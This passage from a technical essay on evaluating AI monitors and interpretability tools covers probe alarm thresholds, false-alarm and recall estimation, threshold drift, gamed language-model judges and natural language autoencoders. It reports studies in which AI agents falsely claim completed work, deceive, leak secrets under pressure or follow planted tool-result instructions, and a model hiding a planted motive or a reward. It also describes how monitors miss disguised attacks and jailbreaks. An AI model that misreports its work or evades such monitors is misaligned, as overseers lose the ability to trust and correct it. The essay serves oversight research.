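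SCR measures how much of a probe's bias the ablation removes. If a biased probe is 65% accurate on balanced data, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and the ablation raises the biased probe to 80%, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. Ablating ten features gave scores that correlated with SAE quality, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. With 500 features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. SCR had passed the first check, since it separated a trained Pythia model from a random one, so passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next.

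Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics, and found sae-probes the most reliable of those tested. Ordinary sparse probing did reasonably well on the artificial data, but its scores often reached the ceiling. With 16 features, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so the audit could not test them against known features. Automated interpretability scores change little with reseeding, but given the results from random transformers, this is little reason to trust them.

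### Gains that did not add up

Many small, statistically significant gains may not add up to progress if a field lacks strong baselines. For *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected search results on TREC's collections from papers at two major conferences, going back to 1998. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. If these had accumulated, the systems of 2008 should have been far better than those of 1998, but Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence of any improvement.

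The papers had compared their methods with weak baselines, often worse than the median original TREC system. Only a handful beat the best of the original automatic systems. In a made-up example, one paper raises a weak system's score from 0.20 to 0.23 by adding related words to each query, and another gets the same gain by matching different forms of a word. Both gains are real, but the two techniques may find many of the same documents, so using both might give 0.24 rather than 0.26. If the best system from ten years earlier scored 0.28, neither paper has advanced the field.

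SAE research could fail in the same way, because it also relies on small comparisons between similar designs. Armstrong and colleagues proposed a public database of past results, so that authors could compare a new system with the best earlier one. SAEBench already provides something like this for SAEs. The handicapped SAEs from Korznikov and colleagues add a lower limit that search researchers lacked. A new SAE that can't clearly beat them shouldn't be called an improvement, however many older SAEs it outscores.

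## Setting an alarm threshold for rare events and estimating what it misses

A probe or feature can beat every baseline and still be useless as an alarm. Baselines test whether a score is informative, but an alarm has to work at one threshold on real traffic, where the target behaviour may be very rare. In the invented case, six out of seven alarms were already false when misreports occurred in 1% of sessions, and developers often want alarms for much rarer behaviour.

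### One true case in 10,000

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour, and that a probe has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million conversations include 100 true cases, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which adds 9,999 false alarms. A reviewer therefore has to read about 105 false alarms for each real one.

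With a base rate of $\pi$, a recall of $r$ and a false-positive rate of $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table keeps the recall at 95% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
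| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

About half of the alarms are real when the false-positive rate equals recall times the base rate. Raising recall to 100% would add only five real alarms in each row.

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is hard to achieve and also hard to demonstrate. Suppose a developer collects scores from 59 honest cases and sets the threshold at the highest of them. The chance that more than 5% of all honest cases score above that threshold is $0.95^{59}$, just under 5%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general requirement for the number of independent honest cases $m$:

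$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With $\delta$ at 5%, an $\alpha$ of 1% requires 299 honest cases, and an $\alpha$ of 0.01% requires 29,956. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent honest cases, too few even for an $\alpha$ of 10%, so the rule fixed in advance was to raise no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

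### A high AUROC with few catches

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps under pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from a manager. A language model judge then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one run, an agent used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

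The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through a smaller open model and trained a probe on its activations to detect explicit false claims. They tested it on 37 runs that contained such a claim and 295 that didn't. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but how many of the 37 runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold.

| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught |
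|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If every deceptive run scored above 98% of honest runs and below the other 2%, the AUROC would be 0.98, but the probe would catch no deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The catch rates are also uncertain because there are only 37 deceptive runs. When the probe catches 21 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

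The table also reports false alarms as a share of turns but catches as a share of whole runs, which averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms fell on turns independently, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 28% of honest runs at least once. They probably cluster in a few runs instead. If Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC on these same runs, at most about 5% of the honest ones can have exceeded the threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate per turn, because each one that did scored higher than all 16 deceptive runs that the probe missed. Even 5% would be far too many for an alarm that stops an agent.

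Gao found an even larger gap with a monitor that predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received the result. It ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction.

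The detector with the higher AUROC can also be the worse alarm. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well specifically at low false-positive rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

On a test of high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%, and Gao doesn't conclude that probes make poor alarms. Counting the events caught and the false alarms at a threshold can show whether there is such a gain when the AUROC can't.

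### False alarms per call and per session

The right unit for counting false alarms is whatever the alarm acts on. If each flag sends one message to a reviewer, the rate per message determines the reviewer's workload. If a single flag stops the agent, the rate per session matters more. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, a session of ten independent steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

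Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both rates. One AI agent held a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and another agent pressed it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations before each call (a request to the model for a reply or an action). Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in sessions where nobody asked for the secret.

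On new sessions with Qwen3-32B, an open model, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in sessions where the agent never gave in, and 24% of all flagged calls were real leaks. These are good results for choosing which calls to review. But sessions without a leak had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them contained at least one flag. If flags were independent, a rate of 5% per call would have produced at least one flag in 69% of sessions of that length. The flags therefore clustered, but not enough to make the probe usable for stopping agents.

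A stricter threshold that flagged only one in twenty harmless sessions caught 10 of the 38 leaks. Even that count is somewhat optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold using the test sessions to show the trade-off.

The engineer in the invented case has the same problem if real sessions are much longer than the transcripts the team used to measure the feature's 5% false-positive rate.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

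A lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms, so the best choice depends on what each error costs. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, the expected cost per case is

$$\pi(1-r)\,c_m + (1-\pi)f\,c_f$$

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the extra recall saves more than the extra false alarms cost:

$$\pi\,\Delta r\,c_m > (1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,c_f$$

The choice between Raghav's two thresholds depends heavily on the base rate. The looser one caught 82% of leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of calls in harmless sessions, while the stricter one caught 21% and flagged 0.1%. In the experiment, where about 2% of calls leaked, the looser threshold is better if missing a leak is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If one call in 10,000 leaked, a miss would have to be about 900 times as bad. A threshold that suits a test set with many true cases can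 therefore be much too loose in real use, where they are rarer.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for a Google DeepMind probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error. One percentage point of such false alarms therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. When they scored the finished probe, they gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, because occasionally flagging these is acceptable.

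These weights reflect both how bad each error is and how rare attacks are. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, they would imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Writing the weights down lets others object to them. A developer who picks a 1% false-positive rate also makes an assumption about how bad each error is, but leaves it unstated.

### Why the threshold data should differ from the test data

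Real traffic always differs somewhat from the data on which a developer sets a threshold. If the test data come from the same source as the threshold data, the test can't show how much harm that difference does. Kramár and colleagues therefore set the threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, and tested it on ordinary prompts that were all about coding. They also added very long prompts, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) to the test.

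The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe the researchers selected for further experiments. The selected probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |
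| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe looks only moderately worse on short prompts, but it misses nearly every attack on long ones because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A developer who tested only short prompts would not have discovered this failure. The selected probe does much better, but it still misses over 40% of the disguised attacks.

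False-positive rates can also turn out much higher than intended. On the planted-instruction tasks, two of Gao's thresholds were meant to give a rate of 10% but gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce an excess as large as the first about once in 600 times. When Raghav set the stricter threshold on the same sessions used to train the probe, it flagged 29% of harmless test sessions instead of 5%.

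### Thresholds that drift

A threshold may stop working when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probes or thresholds.

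In ten of 18 comparisons across 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no probe counted as out of date under a set of published criteria based on AUROC.

This can happen if every score increases by the same amount. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless prompts exceed the fixed threshold. If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

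To correct the threshold after a model update, the developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, scores them again with the updated model, and moves the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels, and it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

The stored prompts used to set the threshold need protection because a few harmful prompts among them can raise it. In a set of 1,000, a threshold that flags 1% of prompts lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to such a set, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

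Resetting the threshold also does not check recall. In another experiment, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one kind of harm. A test on labelled harmful prompts revealed the drop, but the AUROC criteria and an estimate of the false-positive rate did not. Developers should therefore rescore stored harmful and harmless examples after every update.

### Probes in production

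Some developers now use probes on live traffic, usually as the first of two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the final decision combines both scores.

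Anthropic ran the system on production traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version that Anthropic described in 2025. The second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 requests the probe flagged, so those flags only used some extra computation. A 5.5% flag rate would be intolerable if the probe refused every request it flagged.

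The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so its false alarms can't exceed that share. But the flag rate doesn't measure precision (the share of flags that are real attempts) or recall (the share of real attempts that are flagged). If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt and the system caught them all, only a fifth of its flags would be real. To assess recall, Cunningham and colleagues rely on people they recruited to attack the system, who spent about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight test questions. This shows that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't measure recall.

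Google's published figures come from test sets, though Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now in use on Gemini. The selected probe has a false-positive rate of 0.7%, so if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the alarms from the probe alone would be correct. The researchers therefore also tested a system that used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% of requests to a language model. This system made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

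A second stage helps most when it has information the first one lacks. Raghav required both the probe and a text-based detector to flag a call before stopping the agent. The best pair caught 9 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10 at the same rate of stopped sessions. Both detectors read the same input. In the invented case, the tool's log could provide a better second stage.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

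People who work with an alarm see its false positives, but they don't see its misses unless they look for them. The best-known demonstration of how badly this can mislead people is a study of legal search, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985).

The collection held nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches on an IBM system. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results and asked for further searches as often as they liked, and a request was complete only when they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

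Blair and Maron then estimated what the searches had missed. Because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to a typical request, they sampled only from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. They gave these samples to the lawyers without revealing where the documents came from. Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The true recall was probably lower, since they had not sampled the rest of the collection.

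The searches failed because nobody could predict the words people had used. The lawyers were interested in an accident. Critics of the company called it an accident, but people who had been involved, and might have been to blame, were more likely to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One technical device appeared under five names, and the researchers took a full working week to trace them.

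Attempts to reduce irrelevant results made this worse. A search for one common word could return thousands of documents, so searchers required several words at once. Suppose the searcher thinks of each of five words with probability 0.7, and a relevant document contains each word with probability 0.7. If these are independent, the search finds a relevant document with probability $0.7^{10}$, or less than 3%.

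The lawyers had no reason to be suspicious, because four out of five documents they received were relevant. The release committee in the invented case could be misled in the same way if most of the feature's alarms were real, because the alarms' precision doesn't measure how many misreports trigger no alarm.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

Lawyers now have a standard way to check what a document search missed, called an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents that the search did not return and calculate the share that are relevant. According to the law firm Hunton, one court ruled that such a test was a reasonable and proportionate way to estimate what a set of agreed keywords had missed.

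The sample should also include items that the search returned but a reviewer rejected, because the reviewer may have been wrong. Sidley, another law firm, describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which the test covered both groups. For an alarm, the rejected items are the flags that a reviewer dismissed.

A low rate of misses in the sample can still mean poor recall. In the invented case, about 0.2% of the unflagged sessions contain a misreport. If the feature's recall were 20% instead of 80%, the figure would be about 0.8%. Because 99% of all sessions contain no misreport, the committee could truthfully report at either level of recall that over 99% of unflagged sessions contain none.

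To estimate recall from the sample, we compare the estimated number of misses with the number of cases found. ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal search, gives an example in which a search found about 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. Based on the sample, between 0.06% and 0.81% of the discarded documents were relevant, or 60 to 810 documents, so recall was between 83% and 99%.

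Often the sample contains no misses at all. This doesn't prove that there are none, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share $p$ of unflagged items are misses, the chance that $n$ random ones include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After reading 300 unflagged sessions and finding no misses, we can be 95% confident that misses make up no more than 1% of all unflagged sessions. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%.

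Checking recall for rare behaviour takes a very large sample. If the behaviour occurs in a share $\pi$ of sessions and the committee wants a recall of at least $R$, misses can make up at most $\pi(1-R)$ of all sessions. When the alarm flags few sessions, the committee needs to review about $3/(\pi(1-R))$ unflagged sessions and find no misses.

| Base rate | Clean sample for 75% recall | Clean sample for 90% recall |
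|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12 million | 30 million |

At two minutes per session, reading 120,000 sessions would take 4,000 hours. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* gives the same figure for legal searches, about 12 divided by the base rate. For estimating recall by ordinary random sampling, it gives about 400 divided by the base rate, which is 4 million documents at one case in 10,000.

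Dimm also warns that a test that allows no misses will often reject a search that is good enough. If the standard is 75% recall and the true recall is 90%, a sample of the size in the table would contain 1.2 misses on average, and only about 30% of such samples would contain none. Repeating the test until a sample has no misses doesn't solve the problem, because a bad alarm would eventually pass too.

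Counting the misses is usually better than insisting on zero. If the committee read 1,200 of its 9,425 unflagged sessions and found three misreports, all the unflagged sessions together would probably contain between 5 and 69. Since the feature caught 80, its recall would be between 54% and 94%. That range is wide, but the committee could also look for what the three misreports it found have in common.

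A committee that cares more about how often the behaviour gets past the alarm than about recall can apply the $3/n$ bound directly. A clean sample of 3,000 would be reassuring about minor misreports, but it is compatible with 1,000 undetected cases in a million sessions, which would be unacceptable if each could do serious damage.

### Ways to reduce the reading

If the team can automatically check every unflagged session against its tool logs, sample size hardly matters. But if the claim is about intent, even a person who reads the session may not be able to tell whether it is true. Legal sampling avoids this problem because a lawyer recognises a relevant document on sight. When Blair and Maron gave their lawyers the same documents twice, the lawyers' judgements were almost perfectly consistent.

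Reviewers can also read more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold and give each one less weight in the estimate. This saves effort if misses tend to score higher than honest sessions. It saves little effort in finding the misses that should worry a release committee most, which are the ones the detector doesn't respond to at all.

Planting known cases in the traffic needs by far the fewest readings. If the detector catches all $n$ planted cases, the $3/n$ bound applies to its miss rate, so catching 60 out of 60 implies a recall of at least 95%. Unlike the sample sizes in the table, the number of planted cases needed doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is.

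The result applies only to cases like the planted ones, and a detector can do much worse on natural ones. In July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues reported in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a detector that was nearly perfect on instructed deception flagged few spontaneous lies. Probes seem to transfer better in the other direction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception. A few spontaneous lies, though hard to label, may therefore be more useful to a developer than hundreds of staged ones.

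## Scores that the method was trained on or that share its judge

Planted cases and samples of unflagged sessions show how well a detector works at the time of the test. If developers then use the detector's score to choose between methods or to train a model, the score can keep improving after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

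In interpretability, the model that grades an explanation may be the same kind of model as the one that wrote it. Researchers may also have trained the method to raise the score used to judge it, or developers may train the explained model itself until its explanations look better. Search researchers have studied shared graders most closely, because their field recently tried them on a large scale.

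### A search run built to please the judge

In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages for a language model to use in its answer. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each consisting of one system's ranked results for 301 queries. Human assessors fully judged only 27 queries. A language model judge graded passages for all 301, using the toolkit described in *UMBRELA* (2024), an open reproduction of a relevance judge from Bing.

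*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared the order in which people and UMBRELA ranked the runs, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of runs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.89, so the orders based on human and UMBRELA judgements differed on one pair in 18. The study concluded that UMBRELA's judgements could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well a run does.

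*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) bases its objection partly on a run designed to exploit an LLM judge. Clarke's team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches and asked GPT-4o to grade them. GPT-4o then compared the best passages in pairs, and the team ranked them by the results. The team did not use UMBRELA, and its prompt was different, but UMBRELA was also built with GPT-4o. The run ranked 5th when UMBRELA judged the passages and 28th when human assessors did.

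Ranking with a language model can improve a system's standing with human assessors as well as with an automatic judge. When the same team used one to reorder the organisers' baseline run, the run rose from 9th to 4th place with the human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. Honest developers therefore have good reason to build something like the judge into their systems.

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone did. They reordered every run by UMBRELA's own grades and scored the results again. According to the human assessors, the runs got better. But UMBRELA now gave twelve of them more than 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while people gave the same runs between 0.68 and 0.72. Agreement about the order of the runs also fell:

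| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered runs, tau was −0.40, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Two random orders of five runs disagree at least that much about a quarter of the time. The table also shows that UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about the best runs before any reordering. Reordering every run with the same grades makes the runs more alike, which would lower tau somewhat even with a good judge. The inflated scores are better evidence of the problem, because anyone who saw only UMBRELA's scores would think these systems had almost no room to improve.

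### The dispute over model judges

Soboroff argues against letting language models write the answer key. Deciding whether a passage is relevant is the same task as searching, so if a model were a good enough judge, we should use it as the search engine. An answer key written by a model also can't show that another system is better than that model. A new system loses points for finding a relevant passage that the judge wrongly rejected, so an older model judging a better one will count some improvements as mistakes.

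Soboroff acknowledges that human answer keys have the same ceiling, but search systems are meant to match human judgement. He would accept a model as judge if it knew more than the systems it grades, for instance because researchers had trained it on human judgements for the same queries. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already raised a similar possibility and warned that a model used for both searching and judging could give itself a perfect score.

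Thomas and colleagues call a ban on model judges a false solution. Its scope would be hard to define, because the same difficulty arises when one doctor helps to sort the documents and a similarly qualified doctor assesses the result. A ban also wouldn't check whether the human judgements are valid. A disagreement between a person and a model doesn't show which is wrong, so they would compare both with gold judgements from the searchers themselves. In earlier work that they cite, a language model agreed with gold judgements more often than hired human judges did. They have found that models detect spam well but seem to be poor judges of medical text, so a judge that passes the check for one task still needs checking for another.

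Testing each judge is the better policy, but the test has to include the kind of systems the judge will be used on. At TREC, UMBRELA's scores agreed well with people's on a set of runs where most did not contain a model judge, and less well when every run did. A check made before developers start to optimise against a judge may not hold afterwards.

### What a leaked answer key is worth

A judge's scores can be misleading even if people wrote its answer key. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes reports with citations, then gave it progressively more information about how a language model would grade its reports. They used 19 report requests from TREC 2024. For each, assessors had read the relevant documents and written 10 to 20 nuggets, which are questions with correct answers that a good report should cover. The judge checked each sentence for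 nuggets and for support from the cited document.

In one test, the system ran the judge's own citation check on its draft and dropped any sentence that failed. This raised its score for supported citations by 18–20%. In another, it received the assessors' nuggets instead of generating its own, and its recall of nuggets rose by 44–59%. With both the citation check and the assessors' nuggets, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

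Dietz and colleagues do not regard these scores as real achievements. They read two reports on the same request, one from the basic system and one from the system with both advantages, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. But one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy, so part of the gain may have been real.

At TREC 2025, the citation check raised their score from 0.83 to 0.99 in a track with the same automatic judge, and their methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a track where people checked the citations, the methods' scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the automatic judge's scores apparently no longer distinguished between the methods.

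An honest developer may happen to use the same model as the judge or write a similar prompt. The basic system guessed one of the assessors' nuggets without help, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular man. Such overlap would probably have been more common if a language model had proposed the nuggets.

### Explanations written and graded by language models

In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and also made the predictions used to score them. This is less circular than the TREC experiment, because the researchers compared the predictions with each neuron's measured activity. If the writer and the judge share a false belief about a neuron, the predictions will not match its activity.

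The model that writes a description and the model that judges it can interpret it in the same way when people would not. Suppose GPT-4 describes a feature as active on "formal transitions", and GPT-4, as the judge, interprets this to include semicolons, which do activate the feature. The score will be high, but a person who reads the description won't expect semicolons. A simple check is to give the description to a person or an unrelated model and see whether they predict the feature's activity as accurately as the judge did.

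Choosing the description with the highest score also biases that score upward. Suppose ten descriptions of a feature all have a true score of 0.80, and the choice of test texts makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will average about 0.88. Scoring the chosen description on fresh texts removes this bias, but not any advantage from wording that raises scores only with this judge.

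The problem is worse for free-text readings of a model's reasoning, because researchers cannot check the judge's verdicts against measured activity. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) lists biases that earlier studies found in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, for a familiar style and for the judge's own output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude models at several stages of their work on Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the texts that started the training, copies of the models under study wrote the readings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the readings for false claims. The researchers compared some of their other graders with their own judgements, which is the right precaution, but it can only reveal errors that a person can recognise.

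### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also score their method's descriptions of activations with the objective used to train it. The method, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map.

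Copies of a model can't do this immediately, because the verbaliser has never received an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

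The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The original model, which stays unchanged, reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one position.
2. The verbaliser describes the activation.
3. The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation.
4. The verbaliser receives a higher reward the closer the result is to the original, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its error.

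A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from changing too much during training. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), a measure also used in SAE research, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. The reconstructions therefore still missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variance, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters for safety.

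### What reconstruction rewards

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In early experiments without the starting lists, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

The researchers looked for a subtler code in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. These results are good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still expect that enough further training would eventually produce a code.

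The readings became more informative as the FVE rose. On five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, performance improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. Comparing FVE between autoencoders is less useful. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests, though differences between the underlying models make this hard to interpret. In informal experiments, changing the reward formula made the writing much clearer and more coherent at the same FVE.

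The readings contain confabulations, which are invented details presented as fact. Haiku 4.5 extracted claims about the input text from readings at different stages of training and checked them against the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same while the FVE roughly doubled. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The researchers think the steady rate of false claims makes it less likely that training encourages confabulation, but it also means that the checkable claims did not become more accurate as the score rose.

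A further experiment suggests why. The researchers deleted single claims from a reading and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, so the score depends partly on whether claims are true. But deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. If a text is about Korean history, naming a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions probably still helps the reconstructor produce an activation for Korean history. Both patterns were too noisy in individual transcripts for the reconstructor to reliably check a single claim.

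Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are also wary of claims about the model's reasoning, because the verbaliser is a whole language model and could infer things that aren't in the activation. For example, if an activation contained only the two conflicting answers from the rigged arithmetic tool, the verbaliser might add deception because that would make a plausible story. A linear probe has less scope to invent things. Anthropic advises people to read the verbaliser's output for themes and to corroborate a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it.

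If something is missing from an explanation, that is also only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In a model with a planted hidden motive, the motive sometimes appeared in readings taken just before the middle layer, and those readings helped auditors find it. It did not appear in readings from two thirds of the way through the model, although specific habits that resulted from it often did. A release committee that used only the later readings might have concluded that the model had no hidden motive.

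### Editing a reading to change the output

An intervention can test a reading without using the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The reading at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the next line with that word. The researchers edited the reading, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

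$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}}{\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, each $\hat{h}$ is a version rebuilt from a reading, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it consistently worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

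The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original reading was correct, since adding a "mouse" direction might make "mouse" a more likely output whatever the model had been planning.

A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings and added the resulting direction at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. The edit did not name the desired answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not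 reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Training the model against its explanation

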